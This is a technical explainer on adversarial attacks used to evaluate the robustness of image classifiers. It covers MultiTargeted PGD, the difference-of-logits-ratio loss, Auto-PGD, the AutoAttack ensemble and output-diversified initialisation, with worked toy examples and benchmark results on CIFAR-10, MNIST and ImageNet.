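To keep the comparison fair, Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD the same total number of gradient steps as MultiTargeted. If MultiTargeted used 200 steps, 20 restarts per class and nine classes, ordinary PGD got 200 steps and 180 restarts, so each used 36,000 gradient steps per picture. Gowal and colleagues also tuned ordinary PGD separately for each model, searching over losses, optimisers and step sizes, and reported the best variant. MultiTargeted used one fixed setting for every model, the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.1 that fell to 0.01 halfway through and to 0.001 after three quarters of the steps. Its advantage in these comparisons therefore can't come from extra computation or better tuning.

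### The theorem for locally linear models

By the theorem, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack in $K-1$ runs, one for each wrong class, if two conditions hold. The first is that every logit is a linear function of the picture, plus a constant, within the budget. The second is that the set of permitted pictures is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget does.

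For the margin loss the proof is short. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no lower peaks where gradient ascent could get stuck. Each run therefore reaches the largest value that its own difference can take. The order of two maximisations makes no difference, so

$$\max_{x'} \max_{t \neq y} (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_{x'} (z_t - z_y)$$

The left side is the largest margin that any permitted picture can produce, and the right side is the best result of the $K-1$ runs. If that result is positive, the attack has found a misclassified picture, and if it is negative, no permitted picture is misclassified. An untargeted run instead climbs the function $\max_{t \neq y}(z_t - z_y)$, which can have several peaks even when every logit is linear.

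But Gowal and colleagues state the result for the surrogate losses of ordinary PGD in general, and their proof names cross-entropy alongside the margin. Its key step is that the highest point of the loss coincides with the highest point of one of the logit differences. That is true of the margin but not of cross-entropy, which adds up contributions from all the wrong classes. A classifier with two inputs, $u$ and $v$, each between $-1$ and 1, is enough to show the difference:

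$$z_1 - z_y = -1 + u - 0.1v, \qquad z_2 - z_y = -1 - 0.1u + v$$

| Corner $(u, v)$ | $z_1 - z_y$ | $z_2 - z_y$ | Network's answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | $0.1$ | $-2.1$ | wrong | 0.80 |
| $(-1, 1)$ | $-2.1$ | $0.1$ | wrong | 0.80 |
| $(1, 1)$ | $-0.1$ | $-0.1$ | right | 1.03 |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $-1.9$ | $-1.9$ | right | 0.26 |

MultiTargeted finds the first two corners, both of which the network misclassifies. Cross-entropy is highest at $(1, 1)$, where both wrong classes score nearly as high as the correct class but neither exceeds it. In this example, both entries of the cross-entropy gradient are positive everywhere in the square, so a cross-entropy run moves toward that corner from every start. It finds an adversarial example only if it crosses a small misclassified region on the way.

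An evaluator can ignore this gap in the proof, since the goal is to find misclassified images. The gap would matter to someone who needs the largest cross-entropy itself, for example to solve the inner problem of adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues formulated it.

Gowal and colleagues also suggest that the result carries over to deep networks whenever the set of logits the attack can produce is convex. This condition is weaker than local linearity, and it isn't enough. For example, a wavy function of one input value produces an interval of outputs, which is convex, but gradient ascent can still stop at one of the function's lower peaks. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming local linearity, and without that assumption neither method has a guarantee. If the set of permitted inputs is not convex, either method can do better than the other even on a linear model, and their appendix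 gives an example of each case.

### Random linear classifiers

To see how often the problem in the toy example occurs, Gowal and colleagues generated a million linear classifiers with weights and biases drawn at random between $-1$ and 1. The clean input was zero, the budget was 1, and the true class was the one with the highest bias. They counted only inputs for which some permitted change causes an error, so a perfect attack would score 100%.

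With three classes and two restarts, ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always succeeded. PGD never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, but it succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. These figures imply that about half of the attackable inputs had only one reachable wrong class.

They repeated the test with more classes, giving ordinary PGD as many restarts as there were wrong classes. Ordinary PGD did worse as the number of reachable classes fell. A well-trained robust classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD probably misses adversarial examples most often on the models that evaluators most want to measure.

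### Why adversarially trained networks resemble the linear case

Deep networks are not linear, but adversarial training tends to make them nearly so over short distances. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured this by comparing the loss with its straight-line prediction from the original picture:

$$\gamma = \max_{\delta} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top} \nabla_x L(x) \right|$$

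The maximum is over all changes within the budget, and $\gamma$ is zero if the loss is exactly linear there. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 for networks trained against one or two steps of PGD and around 0.1 for those trained against four or more. The first group had 0% accuracy under a multi-targeted attack. The networks with a nearly linear loss were robust, with 45.91% accuracy after training against four steps and only 46.14% after training against sixteen.

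Gowal and colleagues instead measured how close the logits were to linear. For each of ten test images, they computed the gradient of every logit at a hundred random points within the perturbation budget. They put the gradients in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the gradients spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a logit is linear, its hundred gradients are identical and only one singular value is above zero. For the CIFAR-10 models, a few singular values made up most of the total. The MNIST models were less linear, except for one deliberately small network.

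The check is indirect. A single large singular value shows that the gradients lie along one line, but they may still differ in length or even point in opposite directions. Ten pictures is also a small sample. But the measurement did predict which attack would do better on the three MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3:

| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted, same compute | MultiTargeted, nine times the compute |
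|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 88.49% | 88.89% | 88.45% |
| Gowal and colleagues, same size | 91.98% | 92.96% | 92.05% |
| Gowal and colleagues, small | 74.13% | 73.56% | 73.11% |

MultiTargeted had the advantage only on the small network, the most nearly linear of the three.

### Results on CIFAR-10

MultiTargeted was in use before its own paper appeared. In May 2019, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the MultiTargeted paper, used it in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* to test networks trained with extra unlabelled pictures. Their strongest network had an accuracy of 61.10% under untargeted PGD and 56.30% under MultiTargeted. Both attacks took 200 steps, but untargeted PGD used 20 restarts in total while MultiTargeted used 20 for each wrong class, which was nine times the work. The extra restarts don't explain the difference,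 because untargeted PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, nearly three times the work of MultiTargeted, was slightly weaker than the 20-restart untargeted version.

They then examined four images on which only MultiTargeted had succeeded. As in the toy example, the loss surface was smooth, but over much of the permitted region it sloped away from the adversarial example MultiTargeted had found.

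Two common checks on an attack's quality didn't expose the problem. The first was agreement between restarts. On randomly chosen pictures, the final losses of untargeted PGD were tightly clustered, which Uesato and colleagues took as a sign that PGD was close to the best possible result. Mądry and colleagues had been similarly reassured by their 100,000 restarts. But final losses also cluster when nearly all restarts climb towards the same unreachable class. On two of the pictures where only MultiTargeted had succeeded, the final losses did vary between restarts.

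The second check was SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly, so it can find adversarial examples even when a defence has made the computed gradients useless. It left accuracy at 64.9%, higher than PGD did. SPSA maximised the same untargeted loss, so there was no reason to expect it to push inputs towards a different wrong class from PGD.

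Gowal and colleagues compared the methods at equal compute on four CIFAR-10 networks, and MultiTargeted was stronger on all of them. On three, it was already well ahead when it targeted only the top two wrong classes. Ordinary PGD stopped improving as they added restarts. On Madry and colleagues' network, MultiTargeted with one restart per class did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts.

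They ran much longer attacks, of 180,000 gradient steps per picture, on the two networks with public leaderboards. These were the Madry network and a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The table lists these results with those of Uesato and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues, who used nine times as much compute for the multi-targeted attack as for the untargeted one. All budgets are 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

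| Network | Tested by | Untargeted PGD | Multi-targeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | Gowal and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 0.46 |
| TRADES | Gowal and colleagues | 53.70% | 53.07% | 0.63 |
| Extra unlabelled data | Uesato and colleagues | 61.10% | 56.30% | 4.80 |
| Adversarial training, retrained | Qin and colleagues | 53.96% | 48.79% | 5.17 |
| TRADES, retrained | Qin and colleagues | 50.46% | 49.48% | 0.98 |
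| Local linearisation | Qin and colleagues | 52.99% | 51.13% | 1.86 |

Adding a margin-loss run to the nine targeted ones used about 11% more compute and lowered accuracy on the Madry network by only another 0.02 points.

On the TRADES network, choosing target classes lowered accuracy under attack less than tuning PGD and running it longer did. The leaderboard baseline, a 1,000-step run, gave 56.53%. Tuned PGD with 50 steps and 20 restarts reduced this to 54.05%, and the much longer version reduced it to 53.70%. Targeting accounted for the final 0.63 points, less than a fifth of the total drop.

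The size of the difference depends heavily on how the network was trained, so a weak attack can rank defences in the wrong order. Under the untargeted attack of Qin and colleagues, plain adversarial training looked 3.5 points better than TRADES and about 1 point better than their own local linearisation. Under the multi-targeted attack, it came last of the three. Uesato and colleagues' method, with the same architecture as TRADES, led TRADES by 5.07 points under a 20-step cross-entropy attack but by only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted.

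The theory can explain why the network trained with local linearisation lost less accuracy to the multi-targeted attack than the plainly trained one did. Local linearisation makes the cross-entropy loss more linear, whereas in the toy example the logits are linear but the loss falls and then rises as the lead passes from one wrong class to another. Training against curvature in the loss should flatten such valleys, leaving an untargeted run with a single direction to climb. Qin and colleagues suspected instead that plain adversarial training partly hides the gradient. Uesato and colleagues found smooth surfaces, which are weak evidence against this, but they also saw some signs of hidden gradients.

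MultiTargeted adds little to AutoAttack, a later evaluation that already includes targeted runs. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network at 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% once the evaluators added MultiTargeted, a difference of two images in 10,000.

### MNIST, where ordinary PGD did better

On the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, however, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger than MultiTargeted. With 1.8 million gradient steps per picture for each method, PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21% and MultiTargeted to 88.43%. The combined attack reduced it to 88.36%, and taking the best result of all three for each picture gave 88.18%.

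The singular values suggest that this is because the network is far from linear within its budget of 0.3, which is much larger than the CIFAR-10 budget. Even a single logit difference can therefore have many peaks, and a run for the right class may still stop at a low one. A large number of restarts on the same loss helps most. Ordinary PGD had 1,800, whereas MultiTargeted had 200 for each class and used many of those on classes it could not reach.

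The difference is only 22 pictures in 10,000, and an attacker can remove most of it by giving MultiTargeted more restarts. But it also appears on other networks. Croce and Hein reported the same split in 2020 with their own attack. Its targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the untargeted version was stronger on MNIST.

Later attacks did little better against the MNIST network. A copy of the leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms lists MultiTargeted at 88.36% in August 2019 and the best later attack at 88.00% two years after that. Madry and colleagues stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

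### Random targets on ImageNet

Researchers working on ImageNet had instead usually picked one of the 999 wrong classes at random for each picture and tried to make the network predict it. ImageNet has many similar classes, including dozens of dog breeds, so making a network confuse two of them proves little about an attack.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) pointed out in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that this reasoning doesn't apply to defences, because withstanding random targets is a weaker test than withstanding every wrong class. They studied adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to clean and attacked versions of a picture. Its inventors had claimed 27.9% accuracy under random-target attacks at a budget of 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues reduced this to 0.6% with the same kind of attack, by running PGD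 for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20. An untargeted attack gave much the same result, 0.1%. The inventors replied that their own figures came from other, unreleased networks.

The choice of protocol mattered far more for the next leading defence. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added blocks that smooth a network's internal features, and trained the network on random-target attacks. After 2,000 steps of PGD towards a random class, again at 16/255, the denoising network correctly classified 42.6% of images, compared with 39.2% for an otherwise similar network without the blocks.

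Qin and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on the published versions of both networks, using the first 1,000 test pictures. Accuracy was 7.5% with the denoising blocks and 6.3% without them, so the denoising network's lead had shrunk from 3.4 points to 1.2, or 12 pictures. Gowal and colleagues then ran MultiTargeted on the same two networks and found them equally robust. They argued that denoising reduces the number of classes an attack can reach without necessarily protecting more pictures, so ordinary PGD misses more adversarial examples on the denoising network and makes that network look more robust than it is. They noted that this need not contradict the original result, which concerned only random targets.

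Qin and colleagues found that at 16/255 the attack could force a randomly chosen class 40% of the time on the plain network and 38% of the time on the denoising one. This means that, of the 999 wrong classes, an average of roughly 400 per picture were reachable on the plain network and 380 on the denoising one. The typical picture at this budget therefore has no shortage of reachable classes. There may still be a shortage for the 6% or 7% of pictures that survive an untargeted attack, which are the only ones on which MultiTargeted can add successes.

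At a budget of 4/255, few classes are reachable. On a network that Qin and colleagues had trained for that budget, the random-target attack succeeded 0.5% of the time, or for about five classes per picture. The untargeted attack reduced the network's accuracy from 69.2% to 39.7%, so an evaluator who used only the random-target attack might have wrongly concluded that the network was almost immune.

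Random targets can also hide a real advantage. *Local Relation Networks for Image Recognition* (2019) compares a new architecture with the widely used ResNet-50 after adversarial training, and reports that the new architecture led by 0.8 points under random-target attacks and 4.3 points under untargeted ones.

Running the attack once for every wrong class would settle such comparisons more reliably, but on ImageNet, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class, it takes about four million gradient steps per picture. Qin and colleagues left it out because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs. The shortened list makes the attack practical. Targeting only the two wrong classes with the highest logits takes 8,000 gradient steps, and it was stronger than ordinary PGD with the same compute on all three ImageNet networks that Gowal and colleagues tested.

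However, a class with a high logit on the original picture isn't always reachable. In the harder toy example, class 1's logit is 1 below the true class's and class 2's is 6 below, but only class 2 can overtake the true class. An attacker who targeted only the top-ranked wrong class would fail every time. In 2020, Croce and Hein set the list at nine target classes, and from 2022 other researchers began to rank classes by their estimated distance from the decision boundary instead of by logit.

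## 2020: a scale-free margin loss and the nine likeliest wrong classes

Multiplying every logit of a classifier by 100 does not change which logit is highest, so the rescaled network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples as the original. A defender can do this without retraining, by multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 100. But once the gaps between the logits are large enough, the whole cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, as it did for the logits (120, 2, 0). Robust accuracy measured with a cross-entropy attack can then rise sharply, even though the network is no more robust.

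Croce and Hein showed the effect in reverse by shrinking logits that were already too large. They used a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with neural level sets. Cross-entropy had left this defence with nearly twice as much accuracy as the margin loss had. Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD on 1,000 test images at a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more effective.

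On the full test set, one run of the cross-entropy attack left the network's accuracy at 79.67%, within two points of its clean accuracy, while a targeted attack with Croce and Hein's new loss reduced it to 41.16%. The gradient probably did not cause even the small drop under cross-entropy. Seven versions of the cross-entropy attack with different step sizes and momentum, each run with five restarts, all left accuracy at exactly 78.94%. That would happen if none of them moved from their random starting points and those points alone caused the errors.

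Rescaling the logits doesn't always fix the attack, however. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied a defence that gives each class a fixed centre and picks the class whose centre is nearest to the picture's internal features. Its logits are the negative distances to the centres. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near $-200$, which reminded them of defensive distillation, so they tried dividing the logits by a large constant. This lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then moved the features towards each wrong class's centre in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

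Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise to test whether PGD with the margin loss could also break this defence. Croce and Hein's results suggest it can. On a network trained the same way, one cross-entropy run left accuracy at 89.48%, while every version of PGD they tried with the margin loss reduced it to below 2%.

### The difference of logits ratio

The logit margin still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. They therefore divided the margin by another difference of logits. Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ be the classes in order of their logits, highest first. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

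$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the logit margin. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it either, because both differences stay the same. The loss is between $-1$ and 0 for a correctly classified image and positive for a misclassified one.

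The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, it would equal the gap in the numerator on every correctly classified picture. The ratio would then always be $-1$, and its gradient would be zero. The DLR loss therefore requires at least three classes. Croce and Hein also wanted the denominator to favour pictures on which the second class is close to the true class and the third is further behind.

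This denominator affects the direction of the search as well as the scale of the loss. For a correctly classified picture, let $r$ be the ratio of the two gaps, $(z_y - z_{\pi_2})/(z_y - z_{\pi_3})$. Differentiating the loss and dropping a positive factor gives the direction

$$\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - (1-r)\,\nabla_x z_y - r\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}$$

Near the decision boundary, $r$ is close to 0 and this gradient is that of the plain margin. Further away, the loss also lowers the third class's logit. With the logits (3, 1, 0.9) from the earlier example, $r$ is 0.95, so a step mainly raises the second class relative to the third and does little to lower the true class. An untargeted DLR run therefore favours the leading wrong class even more than a margin run does, which is unhelpful if the attack can reach only the third class.

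### The targeted form

To aim at a chosen class $t$, an attacker might simply put $z_t$ in the numerator and keep the denominator. This fails when the target has the third-highest logit, because the numerator is then exactly minus the denominator and the loss is again stuck at $-1$. Croce and Hein replaced the third logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

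The constant still cancels, and the loss is positive only when the target's logit exceeds the true class's. But the formula needs a fourth logit, so it can't be used on a three-class network.

The table gives a worked example for one image before and after multiplying the logits by 100. There are four classes, and the first is the true one.

| Quantity | Logits (6, 4, 2, 1) | Logits (600, 400, 200, 100) |
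|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | first class | first class |
| True-class probability, computed | 0.862 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, computed | 0.149 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy coefficients on the four logit gradients | $-0.138$, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Logit margin | $-2$ | $-200$ |
| DLR | $-2/4 = -0.5$ | $-200/400 = -0.5$ |
| Targeted DLR, second class | $-2/4.5 = -0.44$ | $-0.44$ |
| Targeted DLR, third class | $-4/4.5 = -0.89$ | $-0.89$ |
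| Targeted DLR, fourth class | $-5/4.5 = -1.11$ | $-1.11$ |

The last row shows a flaw in the targeted loss. If the true-class logit rises from 6 to 7 and the others stay the same, the loss for the fourth class goes up, from $-1.11$ to $-6/5.5 = -1.09$, even though the true class is further ahead. This happens whenever the target's logit is below the average of the third and fourth highest logits. At the start of an attack on a correctly classified picture, this is normally true of every target ranked fourth or lower, which on CIFAR-10 means seven of the nine wrong classes. The loss also rewards raising the target's logit and lowering its rivals', and the flaw disappears once the target reaches third place. The difference $z_t - z_y$, which Gowal and colleagues used in MultiTargeted, always falls when the true-class logit rises and the target's stays the same.

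### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein paired the loss with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The user chooses only the number of steps. The first step has size $2\epsilon$, the full width of the permitted range, and each later step includes some of the previous movement as momentum. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

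- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point it has found. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the smaller later ones refine the result.

They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD was stronger than all six on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. It lost mostly on networks where ordinary PGD worked best with the very large step size of $2\epsilon$. They took this as a sign that those defences distort the loss surface, so that large steps work as a kind of informed random search.

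### How the three losses compared

Over the same 43 networks, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin and 48.53% with DLR. The best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% with the same losses. Replacing cross-entropy therefore lowered average accuracy by about five points, compared with one or two for replacing the fixed step size.

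These averages describe the typical network poorly, because the gap between cross-entropy and DLR comes entirely from eight networks, on which DLR was ahead by 11 to 85 points. Over the other 35, the two losses were level on average. Cross-entropy was stronger on 11 of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with untargeted DLR at a budget of 8/255, but never by more than 2.2 points. DLR is therefore the much safer choice for an evaluator who uses only one untargeted loss.

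DLR's lead over the plain margin loss depends on even fewer networks. On three, two defended by bilateral adversarial training and one by adversarial interpolation training, accuracy was 14 to 27 points lower under DLR than under the margin loss. Over the remaining 40 networks, the margin loss was slightly stronger on average, and it was stronger on 18 of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks just mentioned. Croce and Hein concluded that the two losses are comparable but that DLR's failures are less severe.

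The table shows some of these results, with targeted DLR added. The untargeted attacks had five restarts, and the margin figures are approximate.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 44.56% | 45.6% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| TRADES | 55.08% | 53.9% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| Extra unlabelled data | 59.86% | 61.1% | 62.03% | 56.27% |
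| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 40.0% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Kim and Wang | 54.80% | 53.0% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 67.77% | 63.8% | 36.58% | 29.73% |

Croce and Hein used Neural level sets to show why scale matters, yet the plain margin loss did better on it than either form of DLR. Both DLR and the margin loss avoid the rounding that stopped cross-entropy there. The scale of the margin also makes almost no difference, because Auto-PGD takes signed steps in an $\ell_\infty$ attack and checks only whether the loss has gone up. Except under extreme rescaling, DLR and the margin loss differ in these tests only because the third logit in DLR's denominator changes the search direction. That change made the attack much stronger on a few networks and slightly weaker on most.

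### A gap caused by a missing sign

The scale of the loss does matter if the attack's code leaves out the sign operation. Tramèr and colleagues found such a case in a 2019 defence by Hu and colleagues, designed to detect adversarial examples. Hu and colleagues had reported that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with the margin loss. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because success rates with the two losses typically differ by a few percentage points at most.

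They read the code and found that it added the raw gradient to the picture, without taking its sign or normalising it. The length of the cross-entropy gradient is often $10^{-5}$ or less when the network is confident, and can be as large as 1 when the top two classes are almost level. With a step size of 1, a hundred steps of length $10^{-5}$ would change any pixel value by at most 0.001, a hundredth of the budget. The length of the margin gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten, so the same code could still make progress with the margin loss.

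Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the missing sign explained the gap. They gave no success rates for the same comparison with the sign restored, so their conclusion depends on the code and on how the two gradients usually behave. Hu and colleagues told them the omission was intentional. But without the sign, an evaluator could easily mistake the effect of short steps for evidence that the margin loss gives a better direction.

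Omitting the sign probably also weakened the defence. Its detector estimated the distance to the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction. Without the sign, that count depends heavily on the length of the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD. Their own attack reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

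### Targeted against untargeted runs

Croce and Hein next compared untargeted DLR with the targeted form, which was stronger in 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST. On the Madry network, the targeted attack lowered accuracy by a further 1.75 points, from 46.03% to 44.28%. The difference was 12.48 points on Kim and Wang's network, but less than 2.7 points on half of the 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255.

The one exception was a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the picture change which values are kept, so the loss jumps constantly and its gradient is informative only within a tiny region. Choosing a target class doesn't fix this. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine networks, stronger on two and equal on one.

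The targeted attack made one run of 100 steps for each of nine classes, or up to 900 steps per picture, while the untargeted attack made five runs, or up to 500 steps. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra steps. As a rough guide to how much, going from one run to five with cross-entropy lowered accuracy in Croce and Hein's results by 1.84 points on Kim and Wang's network and by 0.19 on Madry's. If DLR benefits similarly from restarts, 1.8 times the computation can't explain a difference of 12 points, but it could explain part of the smaller ones.

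On the Madry network, most of the apparent gain from targeting comes from comparing it with untargeted DLR, the weakest of the three untargeted losses there. Five untargeted cross-entropy runs left accuracy at 44.56%, and nine targeted runs left it only 0.28 points lower.

The largest gains are also hard to attribute to the choice of class alone. Targeting lowered accuracy by more than six points on six CIFAR-10 networks. On five of these, ordinary PGD with the very large step size had beaten Auto-PGD on the untargeted DLR loss, a pattern that Croce and Hein associated with a distorted loss surface. A fixed target may help on such a network because the attack now aims at the right class, or because the new loss has a more useful gradient. The gain is easier to attribute to the choice of class on the network trained with extra unlabelled data. Its accuracy stayed at about 60% or more under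 all three untargeted losses, ordinary PGD did no better with large steps, and targeting reduced accuracy to 56.27%.

On three networks with published results from the previous year's MultiTargeted attacks, targeted Auto-PGD came close to those results or slightly improved on them, using between 1/40 and 1/200 as many steps.

| CIFAR-10 network | MultiTargeted | Steps per picture | Targeted DLR with Auto-PGD, 900 steps |
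|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled data | 56.30% | 36,000 | 56.27% |
| TRADES | 53.07% | 180,000 | 53.10% |
| Madry and colleagues | 44.05% | 180,000 | 44.28% |

These figures do not show whether the improvement comes from the new loss or the new step-size rule. Croce and Hein compared losses only in untargeted runs, so they did not test DLR against MultiTargeted's simple logit difference with the same optimiser.

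### What AutoAttack contains

A picture counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives all four of the attacks in the ensemble:

1. Auto-PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, in a single run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
3. Targeted FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, also with 100 steps for each of nine classes.
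4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

DLR and FAB originally ran untargeted. According to the project's release notes, Croce and Hein switched both to targeted versions in August 2020 to make the evaluation faster and more accurate and to handle datasets with many classes. The change was particularly important for FAB because its untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 100 or 1,000 classes. The targeted version needs only the boundary between the true class and one other class.

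The ensemble still included untargeted cross-entropy despite its poor average performance. It did best against defences that add randomness to the network, where it was stronger than DLR in all nine tests. Such a network may give different outputs for the same image, so a narrowly misclassified image may be classified correctly on another run. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class even after the image is misclassified, which makes the error more likely to recur.

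The next table shows how each of the four attacks performed alone on 49 deterministic networks. The middle column counts the networks on which the attack left lower accuracy than the defence's own paper reported. The last column gives the attack's worst result relative to the strongest of the four.

| Attack | Lower accuracy than reported | Furthest behind the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
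| Targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. On the Madry network, the other three lowered accuracy by only another 0.24 points, to 44.04%. They made more difference on weaker defences, including over four points on one of the bilaterally trained networks. On eight of the 49 networks, accuracy under the full ensemble was more than 30 points below the reported figure. Later researchers tested how much of the ensemble an evaluator can leave out when time is limited.

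A fixed set of attacks can miss a new defence's weakness. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand for the defence under test. Of the four defences that both they and Croce and Hein studied, they completely broke two that AutoAttack only partly broke. AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained network with this defence to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes at each step. AutoAttack gained automatic checks in September 2021 for cases that its standard version might not handle well, according to the project notes copied on Ecosyste.ms.

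### The top-nine rule

AutoAttack ranks the wrong classes once, by their logits on the unaltered image, and targets the top nine. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the ranking affects only the order of the attacks. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack doesn't target 90 of the 99 wrong classes, and on ImageNet it doesn't target 990 of the 999.

Targeting the nine most likely wrong classes lowered accuracy more than the untargeted attack did, by 3.18 and 1.27 points on two CIFAR-100 networks and by 4.3 points (43 of the 1,000 images tested) on an ImageNet network at 4/255. These results do not show how many more adversarial examples a longer list of targets would find, because the comparison was with untargeted runs.

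The attack may still reach a class outside the top nine through the untargeted cross-entropy run or Square Attack, or by accident in a run aimed at another class. But targeted DLR and targeted FAB both use only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, so neither targets a class that starts in tenth place, even if it is the only one within reach, like class 2 in the harder toy example.

Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, has a version of targeted Auto-PGD that can try more than nine target classes. It ranks the classes in the same way, starts with the likeliest wrong class and drops each picture once the network misclassifies it. The number of targets is one less than the number of classes the user enters, so the default of ten gives the usual nine targets and 1,000 gives 999. With 999 targets at 100 steps each, a picture that the network never misclassifies takes 99,900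 gradient steps instead of 900. The library's default is only 10 steps per target, so an evaluator who doesn't change that setting runs a much shorter attack than the one in AutoAttack.

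## 2020 to 2022: keeping a single run from settling on the wrong class

Targeting nine classes takes nine runs per picture. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried to get the same benefit from a single run or a few restarts by changing where the search starts or which function it maximises. Their results are now dated, because the most robust CIFAR-10 networks they tested kept about 63% accuracy under attack, while the current leader keeps nearly 74%.

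### Starting points that differ in their logits

A restart helps only if the attack searches somewhere new. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* that random pixel noise hardly changes a robust network's logits. They drew ten random starting points for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, and the logits at two starting points were only 0.38 apart on average. If the same class has the highest logit among the wrong classes at every starting point, a margin-loss attack begins every restart by moving toward that class.

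Their output-diversified initialisation (ODI) spreads the starting points out. Before each run, the attacker draws a random weight $w_i$ between $-1$ and 1 for every class, including the true one, and takes two signed steps of size $\epsilon$ to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i z_i$$

Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting image. Two steps of this size can move a pixel value across its whole permitted range. These two steps raised the average distance between logits to 6.41, compared with 0.43 for two steps of ordinary PGD.

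ODI helps in the harder toy example from 2019, where only 13.4% of random starting points led to class 2, the one class the attack could reach. The input is a single value, so ODI's random weights are equally likely to push it left or right. Half of the runs therefore start at $\delta = -1$, where class 2 has already overtaken the true class. Ten restarts then succeed 99.9% of the time instead of 76%.

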